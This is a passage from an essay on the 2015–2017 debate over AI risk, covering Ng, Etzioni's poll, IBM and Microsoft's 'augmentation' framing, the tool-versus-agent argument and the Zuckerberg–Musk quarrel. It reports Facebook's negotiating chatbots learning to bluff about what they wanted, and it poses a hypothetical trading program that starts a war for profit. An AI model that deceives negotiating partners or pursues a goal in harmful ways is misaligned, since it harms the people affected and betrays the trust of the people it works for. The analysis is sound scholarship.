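If she plans around 2066 alone, she will start the thirty years of work in 2036, and by her own forecast there is a 50 percent chance that general AI arrives before she finishes. If she starts in 2016, she will finish in 2046, and that chance is 15 percent. The table gives this chance for three starting dates and for an easier problem that takes ten years.

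| Work starts in | Work takes 10 years | Work takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 percent | 15 percent |
| 2026 | 5 percent | 30 percent |
| 2036 | 15 percent | 50 percent |

All six figures come from the same forecast. If the work takes ten years, putting it off from 2016 to 2026 adds 4 percentage points to the risk of being late. If it takes thirty years, the same delay adds 15 points. So two people who agree about when general AI will probably arrive can reasonably disagree about whether to start now, if they expect the work to take different amounts of time.

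Ng could defend his position in two ways. First, he could say that general AI is far less likely to arrive early than the researcher thinks. If the chance of general AI by 2100 were one in 10,000, she could wait until 2036 and lose almost nothing, even if the work took thirty years. But this defense requires great confidence about the next eighty years, and Ng had said that nobody could forecast more than five years ahead.

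Ng's better defence rests on the word "productive", since early work may achieve little if nobody knows what general AI will look like. Suppose each year of work before 2036 is worth only a tenth of a later year. Twenty early years then count as two, so the researcher finishes in 2064 instead of 2066, and the chance of being late falls only from 50 to 46 percent. In a March 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"), one commenter noted that Ng had not considered whether unproductive work might still be worth doing. On these numbers it would be, because cutting the risk of a catastrophe by four percentage points would easily justify paying a few dozen researchers, though it would be a poor reason to move half the field onto the problem.

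There were also signs that early work was worth more than a tenth. At the same conference where Ng talked about Alpha Centauri, Shane Legg of DeepMind listed problems that people could study, including how to interrupt a system, contain it and keep its goals stable. Legg agreed that the risk was not imminent in the way the media portrayed it, but still wanted more thought and money for the research. Within a year Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had published their off-switch game, though nobody could know in 2016 how much of it would apply to a real general AI.

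### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni published *No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. He complained about news coverage of the long-term risks and blamed Bostrom for much of it. He wrote that Bostrom's main source on when human-level AI would arrive was surveys of AI researchers, so Etzioni conducted his own.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI elects fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows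 (41 percent) replied.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 percent | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5 percent | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5 percent | 54 |
| Never | 25 percent | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, 74 of the 80 fellows, or 92.5 percent, saw no danger that people needed to think about now. According to the article's subtitle, few of those who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity."

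### The reply and Etzioni's response

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had inferred the experts' opinions about danger from the dates they gave, without asking whether AI was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who were not worried.

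Dafoe and Russell also said that Bostrom's argument did not need an early date. Bostrom had written that his book did not depend on the claim that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. More than half of them had put the date for an even chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so anyone who had read Bostrom would expect a majority to answer "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell saw no conflict between Bostrom's surveys and Etzioni's poll. They asked whether Etzioni would also ignore climate change because its worst effects were decades away.

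Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". His question was much closer to the one in Etzioni's headline. The result is still weaker than it may sound, because a researcher who feared nothing worse than mass unemployment could have been part of that majority, and Dafoe and Russell did not say how many researchers had replied.

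Their best-known example was Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist then alive, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good warning to the 20 fellows who answered "never", but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong in this way, since people remember Rutherford because he was so badly mistaken.

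Etzioni also wrote that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense and compared it to accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. Russell added in 2019 that accidents had prevented many of nuclear power's benefits, because in the two decades after 1990 the world added capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. This example supports safety work, but Atkinson could also have used part of it, since public fear after the accidents was presumably one reason countries stopped building reactors.

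Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of a personal attack on Bostrom and of designing his poll as a trap. The second charge assumed a motive they could not know. Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology by e-mail. He thought all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, a worry that the White House report had partly eased, and that scientists should judge statements about the risk of AI from data. He wrote that his article had offered "unique data" on this. He did not answer the objection that his data were about dates, and on the remaining disagreements he wrote that "time will tell". By November 2019 the magazine had given his article a milder headline, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*.

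### What a poll about dates can show

Etzioni's poll did correct the impression from newspapers that AI researchers expected superintelligence soon, since hardly any of the fellows who replied did. A response rate of 41 percent is respectable for a survey of busy people, but the 113 who did not reply may have thought differently, and experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting it.

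But the fellows had to choose one period, so the poll doesn't show how likely they thought the other periods were. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 15 percent chance within 25 years would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who gave it a 1 percent chance. Suppose the six who chose 10–25 years put the chance of superintelligence by 2041 at 60 percent, and the 20 who chose "never" put it at zero. If the other 54 put it at 15 percent, the average for all 80 is nearly 15 percent. If they put it at 1 percent, the average is about 5 percent. The published results would be the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to the researcher with thirty years of work to do.

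The danger from superintelligence depends on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, as well as on when it arrives. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that it arrives by 2041. If it then has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk by that year is a little over 2 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the risk is about one in 7,000. Etzioni asked nothing that would help choose between those two figures. To defend his headline, he would have needed to ask the fellows how likely they thought people were to keep control.

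Etzioni's results also conflicted with the Stanford panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Of the 80 fellows who responded, 60 expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

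## How IBM, Microsoft and others presented AI as a tool that assists people

While Ng and Etzioni focused on timing, the large companies that sold AI mostly answered the warnings by describing AI differently. IBM called its products "cognitive" systems or "augmented intelligence". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talked about people and machines working together. ITIF had similarly compared AI to shovels and tractors, but the companies were also making promises about what they would build.

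### IBM's choice of words

IBM's best-known AI product was Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was now being sold to hospitals and other businesses. Guruduth Banavar, who led the company's work on cognitive computing, had signed the open letter of January 2015. In August 2016 he summarised IBM's answer to the White House's request for information in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Banavar, 2016), writing that AI systems "are augmenting human intelligence in every field".

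At the end of its answer, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, IBM called the risks of AI "often overstated," without specifying which risks it meant, and said that people could manage them in any case. It also urged policymakers to make "a cognitive computing and cognitive systems approach" the main focus of AI policy, which meant asking the government to adopt the phrase IBM used to sell Watson.

A month later, in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, Banavar wrote that perhaps the biggest obstacle to calming the public was "semantic", because the term "artificial intelligence" suggests machines that replicate human thought. He saw "little commercial or societal imperative" for building such machines, but always a place for tools that extend human expertise. He listed general AI among the "most common myths", together with fears about jobs and privacy. He defined it as "an autonomous,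 self-aware AI system with all human abilities including consciousness" and said that scientists were at a very early stage of understanding it. This definition requires more than Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on consciousness.

In the rest of the paper, Banavar took the careful version of the warning more seriously than the definition would suggest. He wrote that AI systems should have values aligned with those of people, and that it was not yet clear which values to use or how to build them in. He described two methods. For the delivery van, engineers could write a fixed rule against exceeding 30 km/h near a school, which gives them tight control but does not cover situations they overlooked. Or the program could learn by watching human drivers, but it might then copy those who speed. Banavar wanted to combine the two methods and give every AI system an "ethics module" suited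 to its profession. This was a sketch, not a working method, but it concerned the problem that Russell had raised.

Banavar also expected people to come to trust AI through repeated experience, as they trust a cash machine to register a deposit. This works for cash machines because they handle thousands of deposits and a mistake does little harm. But 1,000 faultless runs can only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million faultless runs, and nobody can run such a test on a machine whose first failure might be a catastrophe. Banavar concluded that the risks were "manageable" and that stifling the technology was "the far greater risk", which was also Atkinson's view.

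Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, presented this message at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017. "We say cognitive, not AI because we are augmenting intelligence," she said, according to WRAL TechWire (2017). Zillman (2017), in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*, reported that she was also trying to ease fears that the technology would replace workers entirely. That month IBM published three principles covering purpose, transparency and skills. The first, in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, committed the company to AI that would "augment human intelligence". IBM added that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and that the products and services containing them "will and should remain within human control".

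### Nadella's partnership of people and machines

Nadella told developers at a Microsoft conference in March 2016 that the future was "going to be about man with machines". The report *Microsoft knows we will lose in robot war, argues for coexistence* interpreted this as a response to a fear it attributed to Hawking, that AI could one day eliminate human life. On 28 June, Nadella published an essay in Slate called "The Partnership of the Future".

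Nadella's essay begins with two extremes of public opinion about AI, the murderous computer HAL from the film *2001* and friendly assistants such as Microsoft's Cortana. He wrote that the singularity, when computers surpass human intelligence, might come by 2100 or might be science fiction, depending on whom one listens to. He took neither side and wanted people to discuss the values of those who build AI, according to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella offers his thoughts on building helpful artificial intelligence*. He said Microsoft aimed to build intelligence that "augments human abilities and experiences", put privacy and security into the technology, and make products that respect everyone.

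Nadella promised less about the future than Rometty did. In August he told an interviewer that "it's augmentation" and that AI "is going to happen", according to O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016). Augmentation was what he wanted from AI, which he thought nobody would stop.

Microsoft was more direct on its news site, where it rejected the idea that AI "could run away from human control at any time". It argued that its engineers aimed to use AI as "a tool just like any other" and that people engineer intelligent machines. But the delivery company's driving program was reckless even though people engineered it.

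### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Each company would have one seat on a ten-member board, and academics and nonprofits would fill the rest (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). The founders said they did not intend to lobby governments. Eric Horvitz, who had created AI100, co-chaired the group with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, a Google laboratory. Apple joined soon afterwards, and six people from nonprofits joined the board in 2017.

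Horvitz said that exaggerated talk about the threat from AI had become an "echo chamber of anxiety" and was one reason for the new group, according to Statt's *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*. But he and Ethan Fast, a Stanford doctoral student, had just analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. They found that the coverage had been "consistently more optimistic than pessimistic", although worries about loss of control had grown in recent years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Horvitz also told Xconomy that research into the social effects of AI had not kept pace with the business.

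The members endorsed the eight tenets listed in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. Most are about benefiting many people, listening to the public, open research, cooperation among scientists, and systems people can understand. The sixth, which is the longest, comes closest to addressing the warnings. It commits members to ensuring that AI is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints", and to opposing uses that would violate international conventions or human rights. None mentions superintelligence, general AI or any long-term risk.

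The omission does not prove that the founders dismissed the danger, and a company could cite the sixth tenet to justify research on control. But the tenets gave nobody a reason to do that research. Members only had to "endeavor to uphold" them, and when reporters asked about self-regulation, Suleyman answered, "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions."

People worried about long-term risk nevertheless welcomed the group. The Partnership had asked Bostrom for a comment, and he found it "encouraging that the industry is taking the initiative", Conn (2016) reported for the Future of Life Institute in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Francesca Rossi, IBM's representative, sat on that institute's scientific advisory board. By 2024 the Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries (Partnership on AI, 2025).

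### A description, a commitment and a prediction

IBM's principle on the purpose of AI made three claims that need different evidence. It described the AI of the time as something that businesses build into their own processes and services, committed IBM to designing AI that extends human abilities, and predicted that such systems would never have independent agency.

The description of AI as a tool that assists people was fair. A sponsored article in Defense One (2017) promoted Watson with an example from a cancer centre in North Carolina, where it found treatment options that researchers would otherwise have missed in about 300 of 1,000 cases. Watson made suggestions and doctors decided what to do. This example doesn't show whether later systems would work the same way.

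IBM's commitment was worth more, because a company that really keeps a person in charge of each decision avoids many of the failures that Russell described. But it bound only IBM, which could change its mind. It was also a statement of purpose, and a company with good intentions can still build a faulty program. The principles included no test that outsiders could use to tell whether a product was helping a worker or doing the job alone.

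Of the three, only the prediction would fully answer the warning. The argument about shutdown applies to systems that pursue a result over time, so if no AI system could ever do that, people would have little to fear from a takeover. IBM wrote that its position rested "not only on principle but also on science", but it gave no scientific reason in the principles. Banavar's paper offered only the point that research on general AI was at an early stage, which is a reason to doubt that such systems will arrive soon, but not that they will ever arrive. The phrase "will and should remain within human control" also combines a forecast with a wish, which suggests that IBM was not sure of the forecast.

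### Whether a tool stays a tool

Some people who had thought hard about superintelligence had already argued over this prediction. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows people that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a tool, because it plans routes far better than he could but only displays them.

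In the delivery van example, the tool version of the program lists routes and speeds, and a dispatcher chooses one. The score still leaves out pedestrians, but the dispatcher sees "120 km/h past the school" and picks another option. Karnofsky's proposal is the best argument for augmentation because it explains how a very capable system with a faulty goal could do little harm. He thought developers would tend to build tools anyway, because most software works that way.

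Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in June with *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. He argued that Google Maps is safe partly because people can understand a route, whereas a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps with effects that only the program had computed. The program could display only a few of those effects, and choosing the ones that matter would require an accurate model of what people care about, so the alignment problem would remain. Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* that a tool that searches very widely for a solution might return one that meets its criterion in a harmful, unforeseen way.

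In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen replied on economic grounds that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Suppose the delivery company has 100 vans and the program makes 30 routing choices a day for each, or 3,000 in all. If a dispatcher needs a minute to check each choice, the checks take 50 hours a day and cost $1,500 at $30 an hour. Suppose also that one choice in 1,000 is bad and costs the company $100. Without the dispatchers, the company loses $300 a day to bad choices but saves $1,500 in wages, so it is $1,200 better off. If the program improves to one bad choice in 10,000, the company is $1,470 a day better off without them.

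This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company and very rare disasters, which were the subject of the warnings. If the law made a company pay for such harm, it might keep its dispatchers. Branwen also argued that agents learn better than tools do. A program that can send a van down an unfamiliar street finds out how long the street takes, but one that only makes suggestions finds out only if a driver happens to try it.

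Several replies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) are relevant to this argument. The Future of Life Institute agreed with the companies that AI would at first be a powerful tool, but thought it might later cross a threshold and become an agent that pursues goals people give it. It expected "efficiency pressures" to make people depend on such systems and cede control to them. Another reply, which recommended Nadella's essay as further reading, described "a rich spectrum of autonomy" between people and machines, with many open questions about the best mixture. If autonomy is a spectrum, a product can become more autonomous gradually, without any single step appearing to end augmentation.

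The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, objected to augmentation itself. It criticised a federal robotics programme for funding only robots that work beside people. It argued that, historically, systems that replace workers had brought greater economic benefits in the long run. This was the incentive that worried Branwen, though the Center did not believe in the danger at all.

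IBM's answer to the White House also undermined its later prediction that cognitive systems would not gain agency. IBM wrote that it expected these systems to progress gradually "from cognitive tool to assistant to collaborator to coach to mediator". A mediator between two people does not seem to be a tool of either, and IBM did not explain why the progression would stop short of agency.

The companies had a financial interest in describing AI as an assistant. By January 2017 more than 40 percent of IBM's revenue came from the businesses it was building around cognitive products and cloud computing, according to IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*. SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017) noted that Rometty had made cognitive computing the centre of her attempt to restore the company's growth. A hospital is more likely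 to buy software if its doctors do not expect it to replace them. This is a reason to doubt that IBM would publicise any problem with describing Watson as an assistant, though it does not make the description false. In the longer run the companies also had a commercial interest in software that replaces workers, because a customer who wants to cut costs will pay more for a program that does the whole job.

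### What the companies sell in 2026

IBM and Microsoft were still describing AI as an aid to people in 2023 and 2024. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) said AI systems were to support people "rather than operate as completely separate, autonomous entities". In May 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he did not think AI was "going to take over anything" and expected it to "continue to be a tool", according to *Humans in the loop* (2024).

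Five months later, Microsoft announced that customers of its Copilot Studio could build "autonomous agents", which start work in response to events such as an incoming e-mail, without waiting for a person's request. In May 2025 its subsidiary GitHub introduced an agent that takes a programming task, works on it in the background and submits the finished code for review. That month IBM announced new ways to build agents with its product watsonx Orchestrate. Amazon, another founder of the Partnership, followed in December with agents that it said could work for hours or days without anyone stepping in. Microsoft also developed Agent 365, which lets a company keep a register of its agents, limit their access and monitor what they do, and scheduled its general release for May 2026.

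The way developers build these agents supports Branwen more than IBM. Most start with a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. On its own it is close to Karnofsky's tool, because it answers and a person decides what to do with the answer. To make an agent, a developer adds an ordinary program that runs in a loop:

1. A person gives the model a goal, such as fixing a fault in some software.
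2. The model writes a command, for example to open a file.
3. The added program executes the command and passes the result back to the model.
4. The model writes the next command, and so on until it judges the task finished.

Karnofsky distinguished between AI that displays an action and AI that carries it out, and a few lines of code now separate the two. He was right that capable tools would come first, but they soon became agents.

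The companies have also become less careful to say that AI does not replace people. In May 2025 Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, although the company's total employment had gone up. In early 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. His statement was a forecast, and he had products to sell, but it is hard to reconcile with Nadella's essay.

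IBM's prediction about "independent agency" is still defensible if the phrase means that a machine chooses its own ultimate purposes, since customers set the goals for the agents on sale in 2026. If it means that a machine chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one, the prediction failed within about eight years. Bostrom and Russell were worried about goals that people set badly, and that danger requires only the second, weaker kind of agency.

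Some of the design commitment has survived. By default, GitHub's agent cannot add code to a project until a person approves it. In Copilot Studio, the customer decides which actions need approval. Whether a person stays in charge therefore depends largely on the settings each customer chooses. Every customer who pays people to check an agent's work has the same reason to stop as the delivery company.

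## The public dispute between Zuckerberg and Musk in July 2017

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, rejected the warnings more bluntly than IBM or Microsoft had. In July 2017 he said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". He was answering a question about Elon Musk. Eight days earlier, Musk had asked US state governors to regulate AI before it did serious harm.

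### Musk and the governors

Musk spoke on Saturday 15 July at the last session of a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, that drew more than 30 governors, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. His host, Brian Sandoval of Nevada, was the association's incoming chairman and wanted governors to promote new technology. Nevada had given Tesla a $1.3 billion incentive package for a battery factory, as Rindels reported in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*.

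Most of the session was about cars, solar power and rockets, and Musk began by criticising needless rules. He called regulations "immortal" because they stay in force until somebody repeals them, and he recalled that many states once required someone to carry a lantern ahead of every automobile, according to The Singju Post's transcript. When Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs, Musk said he expected them to do everything better than people, but he talked first about a danger to civilisation. Governments usually regulate an industry after accidents, a public outcry and years of resistance from companies. Musk thought society could survive that delay with cars or drugs, which harm some people when they go wrong, but he said that with AI, regulation would then come too late.

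Musk also argued that companies could not slow down by themselves, because one that did would lose to its competitors. For example, two companies might compete for a market worth $100 million, and each could spend an extra year testing its product. If both test, or both rush, they earn $50 million each. If only one tests, it arrives late and earns $10 million while its rival earns $90 million. Each company therefore earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. If a rule made both test, they would still earn $50 million each, and the public would get a safer product. This is why he wanted regulators to act on "all the teams in the game".

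John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked what leaders should do. Musk advised them to learn as much as possible, then described a program told only to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It could buy shares in defence companies, bet against consumer companies and start a war, perhaps by sending an airliner over a war zone and tipping off one side that an enemy aircraft was coming. The program has the same fault as the delivery van, because its score counts money but not lives. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, summarised a version of this story as a warning about AI "used unethically", although the fund's owner in Musk's story only asks for a high return.

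Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was unconvinced by Musk. He said that if someone described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He asked what rules Musk wanted "beyond slow down". Musk answered that a new agency should first find out what AI companies were doing, then write rules. He expected companies to complain that the industry would move to China, and pointed out that Boeing had not moved there to escape aviation rules.

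Ducey had found a gap, since Musk did not name any rules. Musk's point about Boeing also covered only American companies that might leave. It did not cover Chinese companies already outside an American regulator's reach, and in the example of the two competitors, the rule works only if it binds both.

Hickenlooper was more impressed. He told NPR three days later that "you could have heard a pin drop", and that he had thought about this more than anything else at the meeting, according to Connecticut Public's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). His own examples of the danger, weapons and attacks that cut off a city's electricity or water, were closer to Obama's worry about hostile attackers than to Musk's story about the fund.

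### Experts disagree with Musk and with each other

Most of the experts who replied that week thought Musk had the wrong priority. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Oren Etzioni called Musk's "obsession" a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and wrote that AI "needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk's remarks "alarmist" but, unlike Etzioni, wanted governments to start regulating at once to address the "stupid AI" already in use, including biased algorithms, and the arms race to build autonomous weapons.

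Walsh had surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most of them thought machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away. He was not too worried about what would happen then, because he expected a "healthy research community" to finish safeguards in time. This is more reassuring than the long timeline alone, but it depends on the research continuing. Musk's $10 million had paid for some of that research, so Walsh was relying partly on work that the warnings had helped get funded.

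Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought Musk's fears were legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early. He opposed immediate restrictions mainly because the United States was competing with China, the objection Musk had not addressed in his answer about Boeing.

Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, argued that people who predict robot takeovers are projecting human traits onto machines. He told NPR that the desire to dominate is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. His argument, like Roger Schank's remark about human needs, addresses the *Terminator* films but not Musk's story, in which the program starts a war only to raise the value of the portfolio.

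### The broadcast and the replies

On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions on Facebook Live from his garden in Palo Alto. One viewer had seen an interview in which Musk said AI was his biggest fear, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. As Clifford reported it, the question did not mention regulation.

Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic" and did not understand the naysayers. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* gives the fullest account of his reasons. He said AI would save lives by making cars safer, and that it already helped to diagnose illnesses and match patients with the right drugs. He accepted that people can use any technology for good or bad and that those who build it need to be careful, but he found arguments for "slowing down the process of building AI" "really questionable". He said that anyone who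 argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for the sick. According to Axios (2017), he expected many improvements in people's lives within five to ten years.

Early on Tuesday 25 July someone on Twitter drew Musk's attention to these remarks. Musk replied, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He added that a film on the subject was coming soon.

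Zuckerberg answered that evening, two days after the broadcast, without naming Musk. His post, which Marquette University's archive lists under the title *Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award* (2017), celebrated a prize his researchers had just won at a computer vision conference. Vanian took the mention of the prize as a hint that Zuckerberg understood AI better than Musk thought. The paper was evidently *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, which Facebook named as a winner that year. It showed that an image recognition network can have many more layers and still be easy to train if it has short connections between its early and late layers. The paper was good evidence that Facebook employed able researchers, but neither it nor Musk's tweet had any bearing on whether people could control a much more capable system.

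Musk gave a fuller answer on Wednesday 2 August, during a conference call about Tesla's earnings. He said the government should have "insight", as distinct from "oversight", into anything that is a risk to the public, and should then decide which rules were appropriate. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and he complained of "straw man" accounts of his position (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*).

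### Would slowing AI cost lives?

Zuckerberg's central point is sound. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars could prevent nine in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 33,000 more deaths, and nobody would blame regulators for them. Eric Horvitz had made a similar point in 2014 about hospitals that were slow to adopt AI.

The argument leaves out what the delay might prevent. If slowing AI by a year led to a million more deaths worldwide, on the roads and in hospitals, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 7,500, since about 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. If it reduced that chance by only one in a million, it would save 7,500 lives on average and lose a million. To justify calling the warnings irresponsible, Zuckerberg needed some reason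 to think the reduction was too small to outweigh the deaths, and he gave none. Musk didn't estimate the reduction either, though he wanted governments to act.

Both men also talked about AI as if it were one thing. The programs that drive cars and read medical scans are narrow AI, and a government could inspect laboratories trying to build general AI without delaying those programs. The million deaths in Zuckerberg's argument would then not count against the inspections. But Musk did not limit his proposal to general AI when he spoke to the governors, and a regulator with power over all AI might well have delayed useful products.

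Some regulation of narrow AI could also save lives. Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, remarked that a person had already died in a self-driving car that Musk built, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*. When Zuckerberg spoke of "safer cars that aren't going to have accidents", he assumed that the cars would work as promised.

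Zuckerberg was only partly fair in treating Musk's call for regulation as a call to stop. He objected first to people who wanted to slow AI down, and Musk had told the governors that regulators should make companies "pause" until they were satisfied that it was safe. But Zuckerberg then described people who were "arguing against AI", which was not Musk's position. In Providence, Musk had predicted that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years, and he was using that technology to sell cars. He had also pointed out that air travel continued after governments began to regulate it.

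Zuckerberg's advice to "be careful about how you build it" doesn't address Musk's argument about competition. In the example above, both companies might want to test for another year, but either would lose most of the market by doing so alone. Zuckerberg, whose company later joined the race to build superintelligence, did not explain what would make the careful company's rivals wait. Musk later lost confidence in government, and by the summer of 2026, according to Fortune, he wanted rival laboratories to review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort.

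Other executives sided with Zuckerberg over the following year, at least about the tone of the warnings. In September 2017 John Giannandrea, who ran AI and search at Google, told a technology conference in San Francisco that he was not worried about an AI apocalypse and objected to the hype about it. That month Bill Gates told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he disagreed with Musk, because the problem of controlling AI was not imminent and people should not panic, though they should not ignore it either. This was consistent with his answer on Reddit in 2015. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was harsher in Paris in May 2018, saying that Musk was wrong and did not appreciate how much AI would help people.

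### The coverage, and Facebook's chatbots

Reporters treated the quarrel as entertainment. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) opened with "Popcorn, please", and a British headline called the dispute a "billionaire bun fight". AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that Musk wanted early regulation, but also that he had warned of machines that could "kill people in streets". Musk had told the governors that people would not react to the danger *until* they saw robots killing people in the street. He was complaining about the public's lack of imagination, though newspapers were bound to repeat the image he chose.

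About a week after the tweet, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language that people could not understand. The stories were based on an experiment in *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper that Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook had published in June. They had trained chatbots to divide a few books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each bot earned points for the objects it got, according to its own private values for them. The bots first learned to imitate thousands of human conversations, then practised against each other to earn more points.

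When both bots kept learning from this practice, their messages drifted away from English and repeated phrases such as "to me" many times. Their score rewarded good deals but not normal English, so they had no incentive to keep using it. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot fixed while the other learned. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, protested that changing an experiment's settings was not the same as shutting down an AI.

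The drift was a small, harmless example of Stuart Russell's general rule about objectives that leave something out. Another result in the paper was more relevant to Musk's worry, but the stories about a secret language mostly didn't mention it. Some bots learned to pretend to want objects that were worthless to them so they could later trade them for ones they valued. A bot with no use for the balls, for example, might demand them and then give them up in exchange for the hats. The researchers had not programmed this trick, but the bots learned it because it earned them more points.

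## How AI safety researchers changed the way they made their case

During the years of the pushback, people who worked on AI safety wrote less about extinction and came to rely on examples that others could reproduce, like the Facebook experiment that showed exactly how chatbots had learned to bluff. Stuart Russell was already describing the danger as an engineering problem in late 2014. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, went furthest. It left superintelligence almost entirely out of its argument and cited critics of Bostrom's book to explain why.

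### Russell's new goal for the field

Russell had long worried about what would happen if AI succeeded. The 1994 edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?", because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about that very much, he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In his 14 November 2014 reply to Jaron Lanier and other sceptics, he proposed that the whole field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted the passage.

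Russell compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job, since a reactor that cannot contain its fuel produces no power. In slides from January 2017, he made a similar point with a civil engineer who says "I design bridges" (Russell, 2017). Nobody expects the engineer to add that the bridges will stay up, and nobody thinks a colleague who checks the calculations is against bridges. Russell also used the slides to answer the accusation "You're just Luddites", which ITIF had made with its mock prize.

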